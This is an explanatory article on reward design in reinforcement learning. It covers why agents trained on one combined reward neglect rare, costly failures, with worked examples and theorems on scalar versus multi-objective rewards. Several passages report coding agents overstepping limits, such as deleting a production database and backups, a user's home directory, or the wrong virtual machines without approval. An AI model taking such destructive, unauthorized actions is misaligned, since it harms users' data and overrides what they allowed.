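# Several objectives in one reward: why learners neglect rare, costly failures and what reward design can do

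## What happens when several objectives become one reward?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software to make decisions by trial and error. A program tries something, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. Engineers use it to train robots, recommendation systems, and the language models that now write code and operate computers for their users. The score is usually a single number, although the people who design it tend to care about several things, such as speed, quality, cost, and never causing a disaster. One disaster can outweigh years of good work, but disasters are so rare that they contribute little to a typical score.

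### Agents, policies and rewards

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and its environment is whatever it acts on. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and receives a new observation from the environment. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A thermostat's policy might fit on one line ("below 19 degrees, turn on the heating"), while a coding agent's policy is a large neural network that takes in the user's request and the state of the files and produces the next command.

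The agent receives rewards during a task, and their sum is its return. A reward given as one number, rather than as a list of separate scores, is a scalar reward. In many setups, a reward also counts for slightly less with each step it takes to arrive. In Murphy's example, each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. This gives the agent a small preference for speed, even if speed was not one of the stated goals.

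The same policy can do well on one task and badly on the next because the environment is partly random. Training therefore aims at the expected return, which is the average total reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The best policy is defined as the one with the highest expected return.

Someone has to write the reward, because the framework does not supply it. If they leave out something important, a policy can be optimal for that reward and still do things nobody wanted.

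### Adding objectives together

Most practical tasks have more than one goal. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot arm that should do its job well but also quickly, with little energy and little wear. A recommender system has to keep users engaged while also bringing in revenue, holding down costs and treating people fairly. They write that the owners of such systems often have no clear picture of what they want to optimize, and that training an agent on one metric reveals others that also need protecting. Much of the work of applying reinforcement learning to real systems is deciding how to trade off these goals.

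The simplest way to trade them off is a weighted sum. The designer scores each objective separately, multiplies each score by a fixed weight, and adds up the results:

reward = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight K × score K)

The weights work like exchange rates. If finishing a task counts for 1 and breaking a tool counts for −20, then the designer has declared that twenty-one finished tasks are worth a broken tool, and that nineteen are not. Designers may not think of it that way when they pick the number, but the learner will act on it. (Weighted sums also have limits that no choice of weights can cure, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) makes the case for rewards that keep the objectives separate.)

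### An agent that sometimes deletes data

A hypothetical software agent carries out routine jobs on a company's computers and can follow one of two policies. The fast policy earns a reward of 1.00 per task, but once in 10,000 tasks it deletes important data. The careful policy checks what a command will affect before running it. That takes time, so it earns only 0.95 per task, but it deletes important data only once in 1,000,000 tasks.

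The designer has two objectives here, getting work done and not losing data, and combines them by subtracting a penalty whenever a deletion happens. The expected score per task is then

task reward − (probability of a deletion × penalty)

If the penalty is 100, one deletion cancels the reward from a hundred fast tasks. But the fast policy incurs it only once in 10,000 tasks, which lowers its average reward from 1 to 0.99. The careful policy loses 0.0001 and stays at about 0.95. The fast policy still has the higher average, so a learner that works perfectly will choose it.

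With a penalty of 10,000, the ranking reverses. The fast policy loses an average of 1 point per task and scores 0, while the careful policy loses 0.01 and scores 0.94.

| Policy | Task reward | Deletions | Score, penalty 100 | Score, penalty 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.00 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.95 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.95 | 0.94 |

Each policy behaves the same in the last two columns. Over a million tasks, the fast one deletes important data about 100 times and the careful one about once. Only the designer's penalty for a deletion differs, and the preferred policy switches from the fast one to the careful one at a penalty of about 505.

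These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but the failure is real. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists deleting or corrupting data among the high-impact failures of coding agents, and warns that a harmless-sounding request such as "clean the folder" can mean running a dangerous command. OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while they were working. So during reinforcement learning it had a simulated user make conflicting edits as the model worked, and rewarded the model for not undoing them. This added a second objective to the coding model's reward, much as in the example.

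Companies have also seen this failure outside the laboratory. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. It did so with a single call to the firm's cloud provider. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to pick up their cars. In July 2026, OpenAI looked into a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In the most common pattern, according to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux (quoted in Willison, 2026), the agent was running with full access and without the usual protections, and it mistakenly deleted the user's home directory while trying to set up a temporary directory.

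None of these cases comes with a deletion rate per task to put into the formula. The closest available evidence is a comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI resampled its internal coding sessions with GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the newer model more often took actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. In one incident, a user had authorized the deletion of three virtual machines, but the model could not find them and ran its cleanup on three others. OpenAI attributes such behavior in coding mostly to overeagerness to finish the task and a loose reading of instructions, and says that the absolute rates remain low. In its September 2026 safety overview of the next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model was significantly less likely to take destructive actions,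 including ones that cause data loss, in tests that simulated realistic browsing and workplace settings.

### What the total hides

With the same penalty of 100, suppose an update helps the fast policy get more work done, raising its task reward from 1.00 to 1.02, but also doubles how often it deletes important data, to 2 in 10,000 tasks. The total score rises from 0.99 to 1.02 − 0.02 = 1.00. A developer who watches only the total will see a small improvement and ship the update, even though it causes about a hundred more deletions per million tasks. If the task reward had risen by only 0.01, the total would not have changed, and the developer would have had no reason to investigate.

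A published evaluation shows much the same thing on a smaller scale. OpenAI asks a model to complete a coding task without overwriting changes and data that testers have planted in its workspace. On the combined score, which counts an attempt only if the model both finishes the task and leaves the data alone, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tie at 0.44. The score for avoidance alone fell from 0.88 to 0.83, but the combined score hides this decline because the share of data-sparing attempts that also solved the task rose from 50% to about 53%. This is a test score, not a training reward, and the drop in avoidance may be partly due to a change of method, since OpenAI had run earlier models with extra cautionary prompting and wanted GPT-5.6 to manage without it.

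Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had examined this kind of trade-off in 2020, well before coding agents of this sort existed. They worked with four simulated machines (a pole on a cart, a walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid) and gave each one a set of safety constraints. The cart had to stay within a stretch of track and below a maximum acceleration, for instance, and the humanoid had to keep the force on its head below a limit. They then trained two of the strongest learning algorithms of the time on a mixed reward:

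mixed reward = (1 − α) × task reward + α × number of constraints satisfied at that step

The weight α runs from 0, where only the task counts, to 1, where only the constraints do. As Dulac-Arnold and colleagues raised α, the agents quickly began to respect the constraints, but when they raised it too far, task performance quickly deteriorated. They could see both effects because they plotted the task reward and the constraint violations separately for every value of α. They recommend reporting the return from each objective separately when evaluating a policy, whatever single number the agent trains on. They also suggest looking at each group of users or tasks separately and checking directly whether rare catastrophic outcomes have become less common.

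The researchers call their mixture naive, and their test is also limited as evidence about disasters because its failures weren't rare. The agents received a constraint score at every step, and an agent that ignored the constraints would break some of them repeatedly as the cart swung back and forth. In real systems, the researchers point out, safety violations will probably be very scarce in the logs, and often nobody has written down the constraints.

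Tracking each objective separately takes little effort, and there is little reason not to do it. It would expose the doubled deletion rate in the example above, provided that the developer counts deletions over enough tasks (a trial of 1,000 tasks would most likely contain none, before or after the update). But it doesn't change the training, because the learner still receives only the combined reward.

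### Three ways to lose a rare failure

An agent may neglect a rare, severe failure because the penalty is too small, because the failure has little effect on the average reward, or because the learning process doesn't account for it.

With a penalty of 100 for a deletion, the fast policy is better by the designer's own formula. More data or a better algorithm would not help, because the learner has correctly learned what the reward favors. If the designer would give up far more than 100 tasks' worth of work to prevent a deletion, the penalty is too low and has to be raised.

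Maximizing the average can be the wrong goal even when the penalty is accurate. Suppose the penalty is 500, and that this is an honest estimate of the harm a deletion does. The fast policy then averages exactly 0.95, the same as an imaginary policy that earns 0.95 on every task and never deletes anything. A learner that maximizes expected return has no reason to prefer either. Many owners would strongly prefer the policy that never deletes anything, since a small company that loses its database this week may not survive to collect the gains from the next 9,999 tasks. A slightly larger penalty would break the tie, but the owner in this case has not misjudged the harm. The objection is to the rule that lets many small, certain gains make up for a small chance of ruin. The direct answer is to change that rule, either by limiting deletions regardless of how much speed the policy could gain, or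 by training for the worst outcomes instead of the average one.

Finally, the agent may not encounter the failure during training. Murphy notes that even a correct reward function can be hard to optimize, particularly when the agent rarely receives informative feedback. With the penalty of 10,000, the careful policy has a much higher expected reward than the fast one, 0.94 to 0. But if the agent tries the fast policy on 1,000 practice tasks, there is about a 90% chance that it never deletes anything. It then receives 1.00 on every task, compared with 0.95 for the careful policy, so the fast policy looks better even though the reward function includes the penalty. This agent needs to encounter the failure more often, in simulation or in situations chosen to provoke it.

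A remedy for one of these causes can be useless against another. If an agent has had a thousand practice runs without a deletion, raising the penalty from 10,000 to a million does nothing, since any penalty multiplied by zero deletions is zero. An objective aimed at the worst outcomes doesn't help that agent either, because even the worst of its runs contains no deletion. And if the penalty is 100, showing the agent more deletions, at rates that match reality, will only make it more accurate in estimating that being fast yields 0.99 on average.

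A rough calculation can often tell these causes apart. A designer who has even an approximate failure rate for each policy can work out the expected scores by hand in a minute. If the reckless policy scores higher, the problem is either the penalty for failure or the use of an average, and the designer can ask whether the penalty is too low or whether they object to risking the failure at all. If the careful policy scores higher but the trained agent is still reckless, the designer can look for the problem in the training.

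## Can one number express everything the designer wants?

The calculation for the deletion agent assumed that a reward can express what the designer wants. This is true with two policies and one kind of accident, because with any penalty above about 505, the careful policy ranks first. Researchers disagree about whether it is true in general. If no reward can express what the designer wants, raising the penalty or training for longer will not help, and the designer needs a different kind of objective.

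### The case for a single number

According to Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of one number that the agent receives. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that when they presented their work on learning with several objectives in 2015, Sutton replied that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

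Sutton is also one of the four authors behind the best-known defense of single-number rewards. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and a taste for risk or an aversion to it. Where a goal is too fuzzy to write down, people can supply the number themselves by rating what the agent does. (Their main claim is a different one, that abilities such as perception and language would emerge in an agent that maximizes reward in a rich enough world. They distinguish it from Sutton's hypothesis in a footnote.)

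Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had set separate goals for openings, tactics and endgames, and then struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned to balance influence against territory, and to play safe when ahead, because both helped it win. On this view, a learner given one overall goal can work out the trade-offs itself.

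In Go, however, the overall goal is already a number. The owner of a coding agent has to construct one from outcomes such as finished tasks and lost databases, and this is possible only if the owner's preferences meet certain conditions.

### Five conditions on a preference

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) answered this question in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories and between gambles over histories. A history is everything the agent observes and does, and a gamble might be a 99.99% chance of a finished task and a 0.01% chance of a deleted database. For an agent that runs indefinitely, one policy counts as better than another if its histories are preferable from some point onward. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out, the preference between two policies can therefore switch back and forth for a long time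 before it settles.

They then proved that a Markovian reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. A Markovian reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. Four of the axioms are those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to say when a person's choices amount to maximizing an expected value.

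| Axiom | What it asks of the designer | A wish that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, prefer one or be indifferent | Refusing to compare justice with mercy |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged | Some forms of caution about risk |
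| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any added danger, whatever the gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by γ, and never reverses it | "Keep moving in whichever direction you started" |

Continuity requires an indifference point, a probability of deletion at which running an agent that will either finish its task or delete a database is exactly as good as leaving it idle. If a finished task earns 1, idling earns 0 and a deletion costs 10,000, the indifference point is one deletion in 10,000 tasks, which is why the fast policy scored exactly 0 at that penalty. A designer who refuses to trade safety for speed, and says that no amount of work justifies any chance of a deletion, has no indifference point and so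 rejects continuity.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states this refusal as a separate axiom, Safety First. Under this axiom, a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe alternative. The gamble remains worse as that chance shrinks toward zero and can become better only at exactly zero, so there is never a tie. The refusal is still coherent. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that someone who gives up continuity but keeps completeness, transitivity and independence still behaves like a maximizer of expected value, where the value is a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order. A later number counts only between options equal on every earlier one. Safety First needs only two numbers, and the first is the chance of staying safe.

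Few owners could follow this axiom, though. Even the careful policy deletes data once in a million tasks, while an agent that does nothing never deletes any, so an owner who followed Safety First would have to leave the agent switched off. An owner who runs the agent anyway has accepted some exchange rate between work and deletions.

The other axioms have doubters too. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that completeness rules out some philosophers' view that values such as happiness and justice have no common measure. They also note that independence conflicts with some common attitudes to risk. They advise designers to keep using rewards but to know what they give up by doing so. Bowling and colleagues show that hard limits on a separate cost can break both independence and continuity.

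### Three policies and a coin

One objection to weighted sums does not require rejecting continuity. *Scalar reward is not enough*, the reply to Silver and colleagues by Peter Vamplew and eleven others, points out that some good compromises cannot be reached with any choice of weights.

Suppose an agent has three possible policies, which score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The first number measures how much work it gets done and the second how well it protects the data. Give the work a weight of w and the protection a weight of 1 − w. The three totals are then

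10w, 4, and 10(1 − w)

Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so at least one of the extreme policies always scores 5 or more. The middle policy scores 4 for every w, so no weights select it except negative ones, which would reward the agent for doing worse. If the middle policy had scored (6, 6), it would have had the highest score for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. On a chart with one objective on each axis, (6, 6) lies beyond the straight line that joins the two extremes, while (4, 4) lies between that line and the origin.

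Neither extreme policy beats the middle one on both objectives. A designer who wants the agent's weaker score to be as high as possible would choose the middle policy, because its weaker score is 4 and each extreme's is 0.

A defender of weighted sums can reasonably reply that the agent should toss a coin to choose between the first and last policies. Following each half the time averages (5, 5), which beats the middle policy's (4, 4) on both scores, so anyone who cares only about long-run averages should never want the middle policy. If the scores were the computing time given to two teams over thousands of jobs, for example, alternating between the extremes would be sensible.

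The reply fails when each run has to be acceptable on its own. With the coin, half of the jobs go fast and leave the data unprotected, and the other half protect the data and get nothing done. A customer who lost records in a fast job isn't helped by the protection of another customer's data. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley distinguish two ways of scoring such a policy. The first averages each objective over many runs and then applies the designer's rule to the averages, while the second applies the rule to each run and then averages the results. Under the rule "maximize the weaker score", the coin gets 5 by the first method and 0 by the second. The middle policy gets 4 by both, assuming its scores are the same on every run. The designer has to decide whether a good run can make up for a bad one, which it usually can't if the bad run destroys something irreplaceable.

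Even if the designer is happy with the coin, the reward gives the learner no reason to toss it, because with equal weights the coin and the two extremes all score 5. The learner may well settle on (10, 0). Markovian rewards have this limitation in general. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, observe that no such reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy, because whenever a mixture is optimal, the pure choices in it are optimal too.

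### Why only weighted sums fit

One might hope that some cleverer way of combining the scores into a single Markovian reward would do better than fixed weights. Skalse and Abate proved that none exists. Take any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on objectives 1 to k. If some scalar Markovian reward R produces the same ranking of all policies, then this one does too:

R(state, action) = w₁ × R₁(state, action) + … + wₖ × Rₖ(state, action)

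for some fixed weights w₁ to wₖ. So a rule that does not amount to a weighted sum has no Markovian reward at all.

The proof represents each policy as a list of numbers, one for every combination of state and action, recording how often the policy takes that action in that state (with later visits discounted). A policy's expected return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for its state and action. This is true for each separate objective and for the combined reward. If two policies have the same expected return on every objective, the rule must rate them equal because it depends only on those returns, so the combined reward must also give them equal returns. The possible lists vary enough that this can only hold for all such pairs if the combined return is a weighted sum of the k separate returns.

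The economist John Harsanyi had proved a very similar result about people in 1955. He considered a group in which each member ranks gambles by expected utility, and supposed that the group does the same. If the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's theorem replaces people with objectives and social outcomes with an agent's possible histories. It needed its own proof because Harsanyi assumed a finite number of outcomes and allowed every possible gamble over them, whereas an agent may have infinitely many histories and can only produce the gambles that some policy leads to. In both theorems, the weighted sum follows from taking expected values for both the parts and the whole.

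What a weighted sum can't do is change its exchange rate as the scores change. Three kinds of rule need exactly that:

- A lexicographic rule puts safety first and lets speed decide only between equally safe policies. If speed has any positive weight, a large enough gain in speed outweighs a tiny loss of safety. If its weight is zero, speed no longer breaks ties.
- A worst-objective rule judges a policy by its lowest score. Improving the safety score is worth everything while safety is the weaker of the two, and nothing once speed is.
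- A threshold rule counts how many objectives reach a required level, or maximizes one objective once another has reached its level. An improvement that matters a great deal just below the threshold is worth nothing above it.

Skalse and Abate prove that all of these fail except in degenerate cases, such as when one objective is always the lowest or when every policy already meets the threshold. Having several objectives is not an obstacle in itself. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) sides with the critics of scalar reward but accepts that a fixed function can combine many drives into one number. It attributes the difficulty to the form a drive takes.

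Bowling and colleagues come closest to answering this objection to the reward hypothesis. They accept that a reward with several dimensions can express more goals than a scalar reward, but reply that each of the extra goals violates at least one of the axioms. A strict priority on safety violates continuity, as described above. The question then is whether a reasonable person could violate that axiom, which the mathematics can't settle.

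### Attitudes to risk

Silver and colleagues also say that a scalar reward can represent risk aversion, but a theorem by Skalse and Abate seems to contradict this.

Suppose one policy always earns 5, and another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would take the sure 5. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function, one that flattens out as the total grows, to the total. With a square root, the sure 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble averages about 1.66. So the obvious way to build a cautious agent is to find a second reward whose total over any history equals the square root of the original total.

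If two Markovian rewards put all conceivable histories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5 (in practice it is usually 0.9 or more), then the total under one is the total under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Changing the reward while keeping that order can therefore rescale or shift the total but cannot apply a curved function to it, so no Markovian reward can express any of the standard formulas for risk aversion.

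The action a designer wants can depend on what the agent has already received. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between an action worth 0 and an action worth 1. A designer who dislikes variation strongly enough wants the agent to choose whichever action brings the total to 1. If the agent can't tell which number it received first, it can't follow that policy, and a Markovian reward can't express the designer's preference for it.

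But the designer can let the agent keep a running total and treat that total as part of its current situation, so that the reward can depend on it. Bowling and colleagues show that the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms suffice by themselves if the reward may depend on the whole history, since the designer can then reward each step with the change in utility it brings. In *Reward is enough*, the environment, including the rewards it issues, may also depend on the whole history. So the two papers are compatible, and one number can express an attitude to risk if the reward can depend on enough of the past.

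An earlier workshop abstract on the same kinds of task was titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. That title is stronger than the theorems justify, because Sutton's hypothesis involves a scalar signal but doesn't require it to be Markovian.

Learning is harder when the reward depends on the agent's past scores. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider an agent that should maximize one objective once its score on another has reached a threshold. That score may later fall back below the threshold, so the designer can only work out the true reward at the end of the task. The agent gets no feedback until then, which slows learning, and its state has to include its running score on every objective.

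### How much the theorem proves

The theorem about weighted sums requires the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, including pairs of bad policies that nobody would deploy. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a weaker requirement makes the problem "rather trivial". If the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy is deterministic and stationary (it always does the same thing in the same state), a Markovian reward can always achieve this by giving 0 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other.

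A scalar reward can therefore select the (4, 4) policy if it is of this kind. The reward depends on whether the agent imitates the policy, not on its scores for work and protection. The designer must already know what the policy does in every situation, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to discover.

Skalse and Abate insist on the full ranking because learners seldom find the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward has to distinguish small shortfalls from large ones. This reason is a good one when failures are rare. Under the 0 and −1 reward, a coding agent loses one point whether it makes an unnecessary backup or deletes a customer's database. A perfect agent would do neither, but a trained agent will make some mistakes, and this reward does not steer it toward the harmless ones.

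Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) argue along the same lines in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They also study an intermediate requirement, in which the designer names a set of acceptable policies and the reward must make exactly those policies optimal. For some sets, no Markovian reward can do this. On a grid, for example, the four policies "always go north", "always go east" and so on cannot be the only optimal ones, because if going north and going east are both optimal in every square, switching between them is optimal too. The researchers drew 200 sets of policies at random for each of many small environments, and almost every environment had some sets that no reward could express.

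They also wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, and tried it on a small grid with a goal, a fire, and a 35% chance of slipping sideways at each move. The two policies they named as acceptable were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent was to move in a safe direction and rely on an occasional slip to make progress. A standard learner soon matched one of these policies exactly when trained with the algorithm's reward, but only came close with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. In this case, a scalar reward could express unusual caution about a disaster, although the usual one did not.

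The algorithm needs a full description of the environment, and a reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Rewards that express what the agent must remain able to do have the same weakness. For example, an owner might want the agent never to enter a state from which it could not restore the data. Skalse and Abate show that for any single, known environment, some reward expresses such an instruction, but no reward expresses it in every environment unless the instruction is vacuous.

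### The safety argument

*Scalar reward is not enough* also makes a safety argument that would hold even if scalar rewards could express everything. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, they suggest, it might learn, for example, to understand tides, persuade people to help and build a corporation. Vamplew's group thought this closely resembled the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They consider it inherently dangerous to maximize a single reward without restriction, and want safety and ethics to be separate objectives.

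The pebble collector example is a weak argument against scalar rewards. The collector is dangerous because its reward counts only pebbles. A designer could add a heavy penalty for harming people and still have a single number, while a list of separate rewards that omitted harm to people would be no safer.

The argument from human error is stronger. The engineers who set the weights are usually not experts in ethics or law, and may not bear the consequences. Vamplew's group expects them to get the trade-offs wrong at first, and priorities to change later. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can switch to new priorities without starting over, and can report that a detour added a few seconds and halved the risk of hitting someone. If it meets a trade-off unlike any it has seen, it can hand the decision back to a person. In their own work on avoiding side effects, Vamplew,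 Foale and Dazeley found that for some problems, tuning an agent to behave safely was much harder and slower with a single reward than with several.

That is evidence about convenience, which matters when a badly chosen weight can lead to a lost database. But an agent with several rewards still has to choose one action, so it has to use them to rank its possible actions. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley agree, and want the ranking to happen inside the agent, where people can inspect and change it. One reader of their post asked what the approach offered beyond the obvious consequences of splitting the reward into several channels. Some of those consequences help with rare failures, but someone still has to decide how bad a deletion is.

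### What this means for rare failures

The expected number of deletions and the amount of work done are both ordinary objectives, so a weighted sum can express the preference of a designer who would trade them at a fixed rate. None of the theorems rules out a penalty large enough to rank the careful policy first. The deletion agent's basic problem therefore doesn't come from a limit on what one number can express.

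Even a designer who wants safety to come strictly first can get most of the way. Add a third policy that earns 0.90 per task and deletes data once in 2,000,000 tasks. Compared with the careful policy it gives up 0.05 of task reward and lowers the probability of a deletion by 0.0000005, so it comes out ahead once the penalty exceeds

0.05 ÷ 0.0000005 = 100,000

With a penalty above that figure, the reward ranks all three policies in order of safety. If a fourth policy halves the deletion rate again and gives up another 0.05, the required penalty doubles to 200,000. Some penalty is large enough for any finite list of policies, but if there is always a slightly safer policy that gives up the same further amount, no penalty is large enough for all of them. This is the same continuity property, applied to the designer's choice of penalty. In practice the designer can stop at a deletion rate too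 low to worry about, though choosing the penalty requires some idea of how much speed could be gained. Skalse and Abate make the same point about approximating lexicographic rules with weights.

Part of the difficulty with risk aversion is expressing it in a reward. Within a single task that ends with the database either intact or gone, a cautious owner can simply set a higher penalty, because with only two outcomes, risk aversion amounts to a larger gap between their values. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers all conceivable histories, but they note that in an environment where each state can arise in only one way, the reward can transform the total however the designer likes. Over a year of tasks, a firm that could survive one deletion but not three wants a far larger penalty for the third than for the first, but a reward based only on the current task has to give each the same penalty.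 The designer can fix this by adding a count of past deletions to what the agent observes. A fixed penalty per deletion also cannot fully express rules that judge a policy by its worst runs or cap its deletion rate, because these depend on how outcomes are spread over many runs or on a threshold.

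## Why does a learner neglect a rare failure even when the reward is right?

Suppose the penalty of 10,000 for a deletion is a fair estimate of the harm, and the owner is happy to maximize the average reward. A learner that knew the true averages would pick the careful policy. But a real learner has to estimate them from the tasks it has tried, and when failures are rare, its estimates can be badly wrong even after a lot of practice.

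### What a thousand tasks can show

The 90% chance of getting through 1,000 fast tasks without a deletion is 0.9999^1000, or more exactly about 0.905. If 1,000 separate learners each try the fast policy on that many tasks, their experience will look roughly like this:

| Deletions met | Number of learners | Estimated score of the fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 905 | 1 |
| 1 | 90 | −9 |
| 2 | 5 | −19 |

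These estimates are correct on average, since they add up to 905 − 810 − 95 = 0 and the fast policy's true score is 0. But each learner's own estimate is wrong. 905 of the thousand learners overestimate the policy by 1 point and therefore prefer it, while the other 95 underestimate it by 9 points or more. A developer usually trains only one agent, which will probably be among the 905 that prefer the fast policy.

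More practice helps, but slowly. It takes about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of meeting even one deletion, and a good estimate takes many more. If p is the probability of a deletion and n is the number of tasks, the typical error in the estimated cost of deletions, as a fraction of their true cost, is about

1 ÷ √(n × p)

After 1,000 tasks this comes to 3.2, so the error is typically about three times as large as the average loss from deletions. Getting it down to 0.1 takes a million tasks. The size of the penalty does not appear in the formula because a penalty ten times as large multiplies both the average loss and the noise in the estimate by ten.

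### The curse of rarity

Most modern learners use a neural network instead of keeping a running average for each policy. Training improves the network in small steps by changing its many adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each step, the training program uses a batch of attempts to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so that the expected reward rises fastest. If each batch includes 1,000 tasks done the fast way, about 90% of batches contain no deletion, and so nothing that counts against speed. The other 10% or so push the parameters strongly away from the fast way.

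Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, analyze this problem for self-driving cars. They divide the training data into safety-critical events and everything else, and compare two ways of estimating the gradient from the same samples. The ordinary way averages the contributions of all the samples. The alternative sets the contribution of every normal sample to zero and keeps only the critical ones. Their theorem rests on two assumptions:

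- The contributions of normal samples average out to zero, so they carry no information about which way to go.
- The squared contributions are as large, on average, for critical samples as for the data as a whole.

Given the first assumption, both estimates are right on average, and the alternative is never the noisier of the two. With the second assumption as well,

variance of the ordinary estimate ≥ 10^r × variance of the critical-only estimate

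where r, the rarity, is −log₁₀ of the probability of a critical event. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity. That sounds more dramatic than it is, because r is itself a logarithm, and 10^r is simply 1 divided by the probability. For an event that happens once in 10,000 samples, r is 4 and the factor is 10,000. For one in a million it is a million. The other 9,999 samples in every 10,000 add random pushes that cancel only in the long run, and they bury the useful one.

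The theorem concerns the ratio between two estimates, so it doesn't imply that the ordinary estimate gets noisier in absolute terms as failures get rarer. If the contributions keep the same typical size, the ordinary estimate's noise stays about constant while the signal from the critical events shrinks, which is just as bad for the learner.

The assumptions also fit the deletion agent poorly. Its ordinary tasks carry information, since each one done the fast way earns an extra 0.05, and a penalty of 10,000 makes a deletion's contribution far larger than a normal task's. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly. They expect the first to hold roughly when a developer trains simulated drivers to provoke crashes, because uneventful driving teaches those drivers nothing, and the second to hold roughly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. The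 formula in the last section fits the deletion agent better. Squaring it gives a relative variance of 1 ÷ (n × p), which is again inversely proportional to the probability of failure.

Learning gets harder as the agent gets safer because failures become rarer. An agent that has improved from one deletion in 10,000 tasks to one in a million needs a hundred times as many tasks to encounter the same number of failures. Liu and Feng report that checking the safety of a self-driving car on ordinary roads would take hundreds of millions of miles. In the car's vision system, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one. Some crashes also require several errors in a row. For example, misclassifying an object may cause harm only if it continues over a whole sequence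 of camera frames, which is much rarer than a single error.

Training only on the critical events would reduce the noise, and Liu and Feng's method, dense reinforcement learning, builds on that idea. They also point out that people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, and they hope models that generalize and reason better will need to experience fewer failures. For example, a coding agent that already knows a command deletes a database shouldn't have to run it to learn its effect.

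### Forgetting a failure

A learner can forget a failure it has already experienced. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues showed this in deep Q-networks (DQNs) in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first posted in 2016). A DQN is a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. The agent stores its recent experience in a replay buffer, and the network trains on random samples from it. Once the buffer is full, new experience replaces the oldest.

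Early in training the agent fails often, so the replay buffer contains many failures and the network learns to predict low rewards near them. The agent then starts to avoid failures. The old ones drop out of the buffer and no new ones replace them, but the network keeps changing, and a change made for one situation also alters its predictions for others. The buffer no longer contains data that would keep the predictions low in dangerous situations. When those predictions drift upward, the agent returns to these situations and fails again.

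A large negative reward doesn't stop the agent from forgetting failures, as Lipton and colleagues point out, because it deters the agent only while the buffer still contains examples of them. Keeping all past experience wouldn't solve the problem either, since failures would become a smaller and smaller share of the data. An agent that stored a separate estimate for each situation in a table would not forget them, but tables are impractical for large problems.

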